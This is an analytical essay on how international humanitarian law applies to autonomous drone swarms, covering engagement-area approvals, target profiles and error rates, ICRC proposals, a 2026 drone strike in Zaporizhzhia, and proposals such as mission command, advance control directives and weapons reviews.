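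The approval fails because the test had no limit on the kind of target. The person who chose that piece of front line may have had strong reasons to believe that no civilians were there, but medics and soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. Watching the area beforehand could not establish whether a soldier would surrender as the drone arrived. If "everything will be dead" is accurate, the drones would have killed a soldier who did.

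An area without civilians is therefore a much better safeguard when the targets are vehicles or guns than when they are people. A tank can stop being a lawful target, for instance if its crew surrenders, but this happens less often than with people and is easier to allow for. Ukrainian soldiers would also have been in danger if they had moved into the area after someone chose it, which may be one reason the test was not repeated.

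### One attack or many

If the swarm over the farmland destroys four vehicles under a single approval, lawyers can describe this as one attack or four. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and gives no rule for counting them.

The argument for counting the launch as one attack is that the commander made one decision, with one purpose, and launched one force. Armies have long planned barrages and air raids this way, and Oktenli's comparison of a swarm to an artillery strike fits this view. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of "the attack considered as a whole". On this view, the commander can do the legal checks for all four vehicles at launch.

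The argument for counting four attacks is that the swarm used force in four places, against four objects, at four moments. Each use of force had its own surroundings, and a person who never considered those surroundings has not judged that use of force. If the law requires a human judgement for every attack, one approval of the area can't provide all four judgements.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees the dispute as a sign that the law is out of date, arguing that international humanitarian law treats each attack as the result of a discrete decision, while in a swarm the choice to kill emerges from many sensors and machines. This goes too far. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls swarms decentralised "by definition", but a swarm can have a single leader. A commander who approves an area also makes a discrete decision, whatever the drones do afterwards, though it remains an open question whether the commander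 knew enough when making it.

How lawyers count attacks matters most for proportionality, because counting the mission as one attack can hide an unlawful strike inside an otherwise lawful operation. For example, three of the four vehicles might stand alone in a field while the fourth, a supply truck, is parked beside a bus with ten civilians on board. Judged separately, the strike on the truck would very likely be excessive. If lawyers judged all four strikes together, they would weigh the ten deaths against the military value of destroying four vehicles, and the harm might look acceptable.

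Even then, article 57 of the Protocol offers some protection because it requires precautions, and sparing the truck would be an obvious one. But this helps only if a person or the software detects the bus.

Whether anyone can be prosecuted may also depend on how attacks are counted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reads international criminal law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face charges if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Treating the whole mission as one attack would connect the commander to it, but a prosecutor would still have to show what the commander knew and intended at launch.

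### Verifying a place in advance

The duty to verify in article 57 applies to "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural, so it covers every target in the mission even if the mission counts as one attack.

Supporters of engagement areas can reply that a person may verify targets by verifying the place. An officer who has watched a fenced enemy airfield all morning has good reason to believe that any fighter jet on it is military, including one that lands later. The same reasoning is weak for a public road, where vehicles may be unrelated to one another.

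The word "feasible" creates an incentive to send swarms with no link, because a force can then argue that it had no feasible way to check each target. But article 57 also governs the choice of means and methods, which includes the decision to use that swarm. If a weapon with a working link could have done the same job with less danger to civilians, the planners ought to have used it where feasible. Lacking a link is a better excuse when the enemy has jammed every alternative than when the force bought a drone without a link to save money.

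The duty to cancel an attack causes a similar problem. It applies only once a reason to cancel "becomes apparent", so, read literally, it would demand less of a commander who paid less attention. But Article 57 begins by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. A commander who could have kept the area under observation and chose not to would have trouble meeting that standard.

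### Separate targets in one town

Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as a single objective when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. The drafters were thinking of the area bombing of the Second World War.

If three rocket launchers are in a town, each half a kilometre from the next, an artillery commander who shells the whole district to destroy them clearly breaks the rule. It is less clear whether a commander breaks it by approving the district as an engagement area for at most three attacks on rocket launchers.

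The wording of the ban favours the view that the attack treats the launchers as three objectives. The ban concerns bombardment, and the drones strike each launcher accurately and leave the streets between them alone, so they do not spread force across the district. The opposite view is that the commander treated the launchers as one objective, by making a single judgement about the district and none about the school next to one launcher.

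This would help the commander only a little, because the duties of verification and proportionality still apply at each launcher, and in a crowded town a general look at the district shows very little about what is next to each one. If the commander instead gave the order from the Bakhmut test, to attack any target in the area, that would come much closer to making the whole district the objective. Such an order would probably also violate the Protocol's separate ban on attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective.

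The ban in article 51(5)(a) doesn't apply in open country, because there is no concentration of civilians. Approving an area is therefore easier to justify legally for farmland than for a town, even with the same drones and the same cap on attacks.

### An empty field and an ageing approval

The case for engagement areas is strongest when the target is something like a battery of four guns in a field with no houses and no road. A commander who has watched the field for an hour approves at most four attacks on guns, and the approval lapses after ten minutes. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but the commander has had far more time and better information than the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado, who had about a minute and a misleading symbol. Kayser and Pletsch quote the International Committee of the Red Cross as asking that users be "reasonably certain upon launching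 the attack" that it will comply with the law, and this commander could be.

Requiring a person to approve each target here might make the judgement worse if it replaced an hour's study of the field with four hurried looks at a screen. Doing both would be better where the communications link allows it.

The objection is that conditions in the area can change as soon as the commander gives approval. A car at 60 km/h travels one kilometre in a minute and 15 kilometres in fifteen minutes. A commander who sees that a square kilometre is empty can therefore be confident only about the next minute or so. To be confident about the full fifteen minutes, the commander also has to know what is on the roads up to 15 kilometres away, which is a much larger area to watch.

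The facts behind the judgement also change at different speeds. A concrete bunker will still be there tomorrow, but the guns beside it may leave within the hour, and a family looking for shelter could enter the bunker at any time. The time limit should depend on how soon one of these facts could change in a way that would make the attack unlawful, even if the target itself cannot move.

Supporters can answer that somebody should keep watching and call off the attack if anything changes. This requires a working link to the drones, which could often also carry a request to approve each target. In that case, approving an engagement area instead still saves staff or time, which may be worthwhile, but lost communications are no longer a reason to do it.

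If the link to the drones is down, watching the area may not help. A separate reconnaissance aircraft could show the commander a school bus turning into the field, but the commander couldn't tell the drones, and only the end of the time window would stop them. A commander who approves an area under jamming should therefore choose a window short enough that being unable to intervene until it ends is acceptable. For the strip of farmland, the chance that a civilian vehicle drives in is about one in eight even with a fifteen-minute window.

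## Approving a category of target

The commander in the farmland example also limited the swarm to armoured vehicles. Software can enforce a boundary by comparing the drone's position with a map, and a deadline by checking a clock. It can enforce a limit on the kind of target only if it has a pattern to compare with the drone's camera image.

A target category is a class of objects or people, such as tanks or radars, that a person has authorised the weapon to attack. A target profile is the sensor pattern the weapon uses to identify members of that category. When a person approves the category "tanks", the weapon attacks whatever matches the tank profile, which may include things that aren't tanks.

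### The gap between a category and a profile

Richard Moyes wrote *Target profiles* (2019) for Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. The paper distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from those that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew fires at a place and time chosen by someone who believes the target is there. An autonomous weapon carries a description of the target, and its sensors determine where and when it applies force.

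Landmines have the simplest target profiles. An army lays an anti-personnel mine to hit enemy soldiers, but a typical one explodes under anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms, including a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, which rules out most people on foot but not a farmer's tractor.

A drone's target profile can combine shape, heat and movement. This can make it far more selective than a mine's, but it can still cover more than the commander intended. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may launch it to destroy enemy armour, but every car with its engine running also fits the profile. The commander therefore needs to know everything that fits, not just the intended targets.

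A drone's target profile is harder to know than a mine's, which is a number on a data sheet. If the drone uses image-recognition software trained on thousands of pictures, nobody can write its profile down in full, and users have to learn from tests what it covers.

Designers also have to choose how strict to make the profile. A profile loose enough to find a tank under a camouflage net, which a narrow one would miss, also catches other things, so Moyes thinks a force using a loose profile may need stricter control over where it is used. The right setting also changes during a war. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition software can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but needs constant new data from the battlefield as the enemy finds new ways to hide. The same order to attack tanks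 can therefore become less safe over a few months.

### How the surroundings change the error rate

A recogniser might find 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian ones. If a swarm using it flies over a town with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, it will flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones, so about half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. Over a nearly deserted district with 40 vehicles, 20 of them military, it will again flag 19 military vehicles but on average only 0.4 civilian ones, so only about 2 per cent of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

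The general formula is:

civilian share of flagged vehicles = (false-flag rate × civilian vehicles) ÷ (false-flag rate × civilian vehicles + detection rate × military vehicles)

| Vehicles in the area | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19 of 20 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 200 | 19 of 20 | 3.6 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 19.6 | 51% |
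| 5,000 | 19 of 20 | 99.6 | 84% |

The software is equally good in every row, but how safe a category is depends on where a force uses it. A commander can't tell from a manufacturer's test score how many of the vehicles flagged in a particular town will be civilian.

Better software helps, but engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from one civilian vehicle in 50 to about one in 2,500 to bring the civilian share of flagged vehicles in the town down to 2 per cent. They could also make the profile stricter. If that lowered the detection rate to 60 per cent and the false-flag rate to 0.1 per cent (invented figures), the swarm would flag 12 military vehicles and about one civilian one, and miss the other eight military vehicles.

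Even in the deserted district, where the chance of flagging each civilian vehicle is 2 per cent, the chance of flagging at least one is about a third if 20 are there.

The danger also rises as the swarm destroys its targets, because a growing share of the remaining vehicles are civilian. After the drones have hit everything they flagged in the deserted district, one military vehicle and about 20 civilian ones are left. If the drones search again with the same error rates, about 29 per cent of what they flag will be civilian. In the town, 95 per cent of what they flag in a second search would be civilian. This is a strong reason to cap the number of attacks.

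These calculations treat each error as independent, which is optimistic for a swarm. If all the drones run the same software and it mistakes one model of delivery van for an army truck, every drone will make that mistake with every van of that model. Agreement between two drones would then be poor evidence that a vehicle is an army truck.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would treat an attack in the town as unlawful. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or doesn't know what else could trigger one. The deserted district is a harder case because lawyers could disagree about whether a one-in-three chance means a mistaken strike is to be expected.

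At 30 seconds each, a person could check the roughly 39 flagged vehicles in the town in about 20 minutes. Software that makes too many mistakes to attack on its own can still help find possible targets for a person to check.

### Who verifies the individual vehicle

The law requires attackers to verify that what they attack is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asks how they can do so when a person chooses only a category of target and the machine finds the individual targets within it.

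Sari splits verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, determining whether the target is legally a military objective, and identifying which person or object is the target. A commander can do much of this before launch. Intelligence may show that an enemy tank company is in the valley, tests may show how often the software confuses tanks with other vehicles, and a lawyer can confirm that enemy tanks are military objectives. But nobody can confirm that the object behind the barn is one of those tanks until a drone finds it. Sari concludes that the duty to verify applies to that particular object, so the commander cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon.

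The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessment before activation, because nobody intervenes afterwards. It would make the user answer for every strike that could follow, whoever or whatever triggers it. The user can do this only by restricting the weapon so tightly that any strike it could make would be lawful.

Sari's view seems more accurate about what a commander can know at launch, since a judgement about tanks in general doesn't settle whether a particular object is a tank. But it complicates proportionality, because attackers can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only once they have a military objective. If verification is unfinished at launch, that weighing is unfinished too. Either a person has to complete both later, which requires a link to the weapon, or software has to do part of the verification and weighing. The ICRC's approach avoids this problem only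 where the restrictions leave almost no chance of the weapon encountering something unexpected.

The law also bans attacks that aren't directed at a "specific military objective". According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2023), lawyers disagree about how specific the objective has to be for a weapon that works from a programmed profile, and some argue that a whole class of targets is enough. On that reading, "enemy tanks in this valley" could qualify. But the duty to verify targets is separate, so lawyers who accept a class as specific enough would still have to explain who verifies each tank.

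### Military by nature or by use

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars contribute to military action by their nature. In the ICRC's examples, a hill can qualify by its location, a hotel housing troops qualifies by its use, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross qualifies by its purpose, meaning its intended future use.

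The ICRC wants a treaty to allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, partly because the status of such objects rarely changes between launch and strike. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout, so even a weapon that recognised buses perfectly would attack it unlawfully.

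The other reason is that some military targets resemble civilian objects less than others do. A weapon that listens for the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for ordinary trucks carrying enemy soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing families. In terms of the base-rate example, a tank recogniser can have a lower false-flag rate because tanks have fewer civilian lookalikes.

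The restriction would mostly preserve existing practice. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under human supervision. Sari describes much the same pattern but expects better recognition software to end it by letting forces search for more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

The main drawback is military. Armies carry many soldiers and supplies in ordinary trucks, vans and pickups, and a force could no longer let a swarm attack these on its own. The enemy would have another reason to use civilian vehicles, which could put other drivers at greater risk. Trucks are targets that a person needs to look at, and a person could still approve an attack on one full of ammunition. But the force would lose the ability to attack such trucks when nobody has time to look at them or the link is down.

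The restriction would also fail to prevent some unlawful attacks. Some armies build armoured ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers, and a heat sensor may not detect the red cross painted on the side. A burnt-out tank still has the shape of a tank, but attacking it would bring no military advantage. A working tank may be parked beside a school. Limiting the category to military objects makes it much more likely that the weapon hits something military, but doesn't show whether civilians are nearby.

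### Weapons that target people

The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles the treaty ban on anti-personnel mines.

A camera cannot detect that someone is an enemy fighter, so software has to rely on signs the camera can detect. In a later paper on targeting people, Article 36 (2019) says such systems track people through contours, features, gestures and similar "proxy" indicators. A profile might combine a human shape with a long object in the hands, which would also fit a farmer carrying a spade.

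Whether a person can lawfully be attacked can also depend on facts that no camera records. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Someone who does this to help the other side is taking a direct part in hostilities and can lawfully be attacked while doing so, but someone who steals the weapons to sell them remains protected.

Wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected too, but a drone may not recognise them. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to lift the rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. A soldier's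 legal status can also change within seconds.

The law of war forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury may break this rule, particularly in swarms or on a large scale, because drones would keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight. If the first drone wounds a soldier, the second still detects a human shape and may attack again. The rule normally concerns what a commander orders or intends, so the argument is strongest against a commander who knows that the drones will go on attacking the wounded and launches them anyway.

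Campaigners also give moral reasons. Kayser and Pletsch write that targeting people from simplified representations, without human moral agency, undermines human dignity. They and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also warn that software can be biased against groups that already face discrimination. Stop Killer Robots thinks developers can reduce this bias but never eliminate it.

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons and argue that existing law is enough. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* supports part of that position. It checks the claim that people must make the judgement against what states do and say, and concludes that the law does not currently require human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. If so, a weapon isn't unlawful merely because software selects a person as a target. But the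 ICRC is asking states to add a rule, and a finding about current law doesn't show that the new rule would be a bad one.

A better objection is that existing law already forbids attacks on the wounded and those who surrender. A commander who can't ensure that a weapon will spare them may not launch it, so a ban would change the outcome only where a commander could ensure this. The ICRC itself says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations. An opponent of a ban might suggest a ten-minute attack on troops crossing open ground that civilians left months ago. Such an attack would pose little danger to civilians, but some of the troops will be wounded within the first minute, and the weapon would have to spare them.

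Opponents can also point out that the law allows commanders to shell a trench, even though an artillery shell can't recognise surrender. The comparison has some force, because the law doesn't require weapons to spare every wounded soldier. But gunners choose which trench to shell and when, and they can stop firing when they learn that the defenders have given up. Drones that search for individual people could follow those who crawl away, and without a communications link nobody could call them off.

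Human soldiers also kill people who are trying to surrender, sometimes out of fear or anger. A drone has no life to protect, so its designers could program it to wait when a person's behaviour is ambiguous. This is a serious argument for drones, but settling it would require comparing the error rates of soldiers and machines under similar conditions. Also, if soldiers learn that a drone spares anyone who lies still, many will lie still until it leaves and then go on fighting. Pretending to be wounded in order to attack is illegal, but a force that keeps losing people this way will want to make its drones less cautious.

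Under the proposed ban, a crew could still die in a strike on a tank that no person selected. Moyes explained in an interview for Article 36 that the moral line is against systems that sense people and reduce them to objects, while other rules would cover objects with people inside. The dignity argument doesn't make clear why killing a tank crew this way is more acceptable than targeting a soldier on foot. The legal argument is stronger here because a tank's status changes less often than a soldier's.

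### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and investigators later told the New York Times that the drone had no link to an operator and that its software was meant to choose the final target.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigators' evidence. The drones in the attack had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found small Nvidia computers containing unencrypted pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing the kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then looks nearby for an object such as a propane tank.

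The drone did not reach the tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building beside the petrol station and exploded there. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says that it hit a wall and that the debris killed the three people.

There is good evidence that Russia is testing such drones. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its products. The evidence about the drone that killed the three people is less direct. Its wreckage doesn't appear in the newspaper's article, and Tu.no reports that investigators analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian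 Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who also wrote about Spider's Web, told the New York Times that the incident was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

One drone, not a swarm, caused the deaths. It was flying in a group of about six, but none was transmitting radio signals, and investigators have not reported any coordination among them.

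The case provides some evidence about how accurately the drone flew, but little about how well such software identifies targets. The drone hit a building, which a drone with a human pilot could also have done. Its software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly or may never have seen them.

The case mainly shows a problem with the category, because propane tanks aren't military by nature. A petrol station could become a military objective if it fuelled army vehicles, but its tanks would look the same to a camera either way. A perfectly accurate strike would have hit propane tanks at a place where civilians buy fuel, and the explosion could have killed more than three people. The ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature would have ruled out the attack regardless of the drone's accuracy.

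Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But according to the Ukrainian account, they also selected a particular petrol station, and the software selected only what to hit there. Requiring a person to approve each target would not have protected the station from operators who wanted to attack it. A live link could have helped only if the person watching saw the people nearby and was willing to turn the drone away.

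## Control through orders and design before launch

Limits on place, time, number and target category are orders that people give before launch. Similarly, commanders of human troops seldom choose each person their soldiers shoot at, but they set the goal, the limits and the conditions for stopping, and are responsible for the result. Several writers on military robots propose that people control swarms the same way.

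### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command" as the standard. It defines control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. It argues that this oversight slows the machine down and lets an enemy attack the link between operator and machine. Under command, a machine acts by itself within the commander's intent, which states the operation's purpose, method and desired end state.

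Their model is mission command, a philosophy with Prussian origins that NATO and many Western armies have adopted. The commander tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves them to work out how. Subordinates should use "disciplined initiative", which means acting independently within the commander's intent. A machine could also divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines, as a swarm would have to do.

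Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier away from a battle. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour after learning of it.

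That freedom is dangerous in a weapon, even though most people would want an ambulance to have it. Suppose the swarm over the farmland has used its four permitted attacks and lost its link when it finds a fifth armoured vehicle driving towards friendly troops. If the commander's purpose was to protect those troops, a fifth attack would serve that purpose but exceed the limit. The commander could approve the attack afterwards, but that would not undo the harm if the vehicle was an armoured ambulance.

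Mission command works among people partly because subordinates may depart from an order's exact wording to serve its purpose. A swarm's orders therefore need to state the goal separately from the limits, so that the software may vary how it pursues the goal without ever reinterpreting the limits.

It is also unclear how well machines can follow a commander's intent. Bunker's earlier assessment found that machines could accept risk, could not take part in mutual trust, and only partly satisfied four other principles of mission command, including understanding and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four partial ratings to "yes", partly because of how the vehicle behaves in their story. But a story can't show that real machines interpret orders well. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of a shared mission.

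### Advance control directives

The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier paper with a more detailed proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023). The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, which a patient signs to say which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. An advance control directive would do something similar for a commander who will be out of contact with a machine or unable to keep up with it.

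The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast events so that people could think through each decision. The commander responsible for the system would then sign the directive. More senior commanders would need only a summary, but Devitt suggests they should understand every directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for the system's use.

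Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
- the conditions it can work in
- the missions it may carry out, with their parameters
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering damaged machines
- the records it must keep for later review

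The entry on responsibility separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised. The manufacturer may have to answer for a navigation fault that sends a drone outside the approved strip, but the commander should answer for drawing that strip across a busy road.

Devitt also considers whether the whole planning team should share responsibility, but concludes that in war it is critical to tie actions to specific people. Hepworth and colleagues instead place accountability with the military unit. A unit can improve its training after a mistake, but a court can't imprison a unit, and its members can each blame the others. A named signatory makes it harder to shift blame, provided that the signatory knew enough. Devitt argues that commanders who received only partial information to suit someone's agenda could not be morally responsible for what they signed.

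A directive applies for a specified period in which people cannot intervene. Patients can revoke an advance medical directive for as long as they can decide and communicate, but a commander who has lost the link to the swarm can't withdraw a directive.

Devitt reports extensive evidence that medical care directives have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. Devitt responds that designers can restrict a machine to the few functions that people can plan for adequately. This is plausible for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but much less plausible for a swarm in a town.

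Another difference is that patients make directives about their own bodies, whereas the people near a swarm's targets have not consented. A directive can show that a commander thought carefully about the danger to these people, but signing it doesn't make the attack lawful.

### Choosing from a playbook

A playbook is a set of group behaviours, or plays, that engineers have programmed and tested, such as surrounding a building or searching a valley. The operator picks a play and the swarm carries it out. Verbruggen expected this to become the most common way of controlling swarms in battle. The OFFSET commanders did something similar when they ordered tactics for their robots.

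Engineers often find swarm behaviours by trial and error. They change the rules each drone follows and rerun the swarm until it does what they want. For an operator, choosing a tested behaviour is therefore safer than improvising an instruction whose effect on the swarm nobody has seen.

Verbruggen objects that playbooks reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operators', and make it hard to change course when the situation changes. Suppose an operator wants to attack guns but leave trucks alone, and the menu offers only "search and report" and "search and attack". The operator has to choose, perhaps while under fire, between leaving the guns alone and risking attacking the trucks too.

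Designers could give the operator more say, as a comparison of two air-defence systems shows. Patriot crews choose among a few preset modes. With Aegis, the American naval system, commanders write a "doctrine" for each mission that limits how the system may act, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. A playbook would be closer to Aegis if the operator had to fill in the area, time, number of attacks and target category for each play. This doesn't protect against every human error. The USS Vincennes had Aegis when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down in 1988.

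Giving operators more choice also gives engineers more to test. Ten fixed plays are only ten versions, but if each play has four settings, with five possible values per setting, there are 6,250. Engineers can test only some of these thoroughly, so an operator who tailors a play to the mission may be the first person to use that version of it.

### Orders in plain English

The US military wants operators to be able to give orders that aren't on a menu. In January, the Defense Innovation Unit (2026), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced up to $100 million in prizes through its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator program for software that turns spoken or typed orders into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group is one of the sponsors, wants people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities",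 much as they would to troops. He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

That understanding may be harder to ensure than the translation, because the software is meant for people without special training (Breaking Defense, *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, 2026). The department had not published the competition's results by 19 November, when Newsroom America relayed its latest statement, so outsiders can't yet tell how reliably the software interprets orders.

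One sample order in the guidance for companies tells vehicles to hold position and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't define a threat or specify how to respond if one crosses. A soldier would fill these gaps from training and the earlier briefing, but software might treat the order as permission to attack.

Mistakes can enter at several other points. Speech recognition may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty". If the order is "attack the launchers beside the trucks that are moving", the software has to determine whether "that are moving" describes the launchers or the trucks. "Near the bridge" has no exact boundary, so the software must set one. If the drones have no behaviour that matches the order, the software may substitute the most similar one.

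OpenAI's part in the competition is limited to translating commanders' voice orders into digital instructions, according to people cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). They said its technology would not operate the swarm or have authority over targeting. Several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. But translation can still change who gets attacked, even if the software doesn't select targets. If it turns "armoured vehicles" into a category that includes every tracked vehicle, farmers' tracked tractors become possible targets.

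The vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story repeats its mission back to the commander before it leaves. For a swarm, repeating the same words would not reveal most misunderstandings. A more useful check would show the translated order: the boundary on a map, the time limit, the maximum number of attacks and pictures of objects that fit the target category. The operator could then correct the order before launch, when there is usually more time than during an attack.

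The guidance also requires the software to work when communications are intermittent and to show operators whether they can reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who wrongly believes an abort button still works may approve a riskier mission than one who knows the link is down.

A related American test, Swarm Forge, shows that public descriptions can leave it unclear who chose the targets. On 8 January one drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets. The lead drone may have recognised targets that the operator had already designated, but the two accounts don't establish this.

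### Reviewing the weapon before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty starts while a state is still studying or developing the weapon, when changing the design is easiest. A weapon that passes this review can still be used unlawfully, so a legal adviser also has to consider each mission before launch.

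In the commentary for the Lieber Institute, Oktenli proposes that reviewers should be able to say where human judgement sits in each mode of operation. For an imaginary swarm, the answer might look like this:

| Mode | How the swarm gets its targets | Last human judgement about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Link working | A person approves each one | Just before the attack |
| Link lost, finishing approved attacks | It keeps those already approved | Before the link failed |
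| Link lost, searching for new targets | Software matches objects to a category | At launch, about the category only |
| Lead drone destroyed | A replacement makes a new plan | Depends on whether it may add targets |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this swarm as having a human in the loop, because the first row describes its normal mode. The review would reveal what the third row describes and require the designers to settle the fourth.

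The proposal is limited because states review their own weapons and seldom publish the results. A reviewer could also write "at launch" in every row and still pass the weapon, if current law doesn't require a human judgement about each target. A software update can also move the human decision without changing any hardware, for example by letting a replacement leader add targets, so reviewers would have to review the weapon again after such updates.

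Reviewers would also need to assess the combined effect of the drones' actions. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a series of steps that look harmless can combine into serious harm. For example, three drones might each block one road out of a village. Each action might be permissible alone, but together they would trap the residents beside a target.

*Synthesized Command Control*, a paper from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, proposes building the commander's intent into the algorithm in advance, so that the machine need not stop for human input. It points out that by the time a person makes the final decision, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. Building in the commander's intent would give people influence over those earlier steps, which approving a target at the end does not. But this guidance,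 like the approval of an area, can go out of date.

### What a record can prove

Oktenli also wants autonomous weapons to keep complete, tamper-evident records, meaning that nobody can alter them without leaving a trace. One common method attaches a code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone changes an entry, its code no longer matches, and if they correct that code, the next one no longer matches. Someone other than the record keeper has to hold a copy of the codes, because a person with the only copy could recalculate them all.

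Such a record can show whether the sensors agreed, how likely the software rated an object to be a target, what that estimate was based on, whether the software's assessment fluctuated, and when each step happened. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would also include the operator's inputs. Investigators could then see, for example, that a commander approved an area at 14:00 and that a drone attacked a truck there at 14:06 although two of its sensors disagreed.

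The record can't show that the truck was military, because a log can accurately record a mistaken identification. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has only put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Oktenli warns that an enemy could also feed a swarm a slowly distorted picture of its surroundings for weeks while the swarm's records stayed perfectly consistent.

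A log can prove that someone using an operator's account pressed "approve" two seconds after a picture appeared, which is good evidence that the person hardly looked at it. A 30-second gap is weaker evidence of careful thought, because the operator may have been doing something else.

Attack drones also tend to destroy their own records. Devitt expects a machine to hand over its record when communications resume, but a drone that explodes on its target will be gone by then. It would have to copy the record to other drones or send it out before the strike, and jamming could prevent both.

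### Troops, shells and swarms

The comparison with troops leaves out several things soldiers do. A soldier ordered to fire on a farmhouse can report that there are children in the yard, and must refuse a clearly criminal order. Soldiers can usually recognise when someone is surrendering, even if they sometimes ignore it. They also know they can be jailed for killing a prisoner.

Software can imitate some of this. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle requests guidance when it reaches its limits. A drone could also hold fire in unexpected situations, but only the kinds that its designers anticipated and its sensors can detect. Software cannot reproduce the deterrent effect of punishment.

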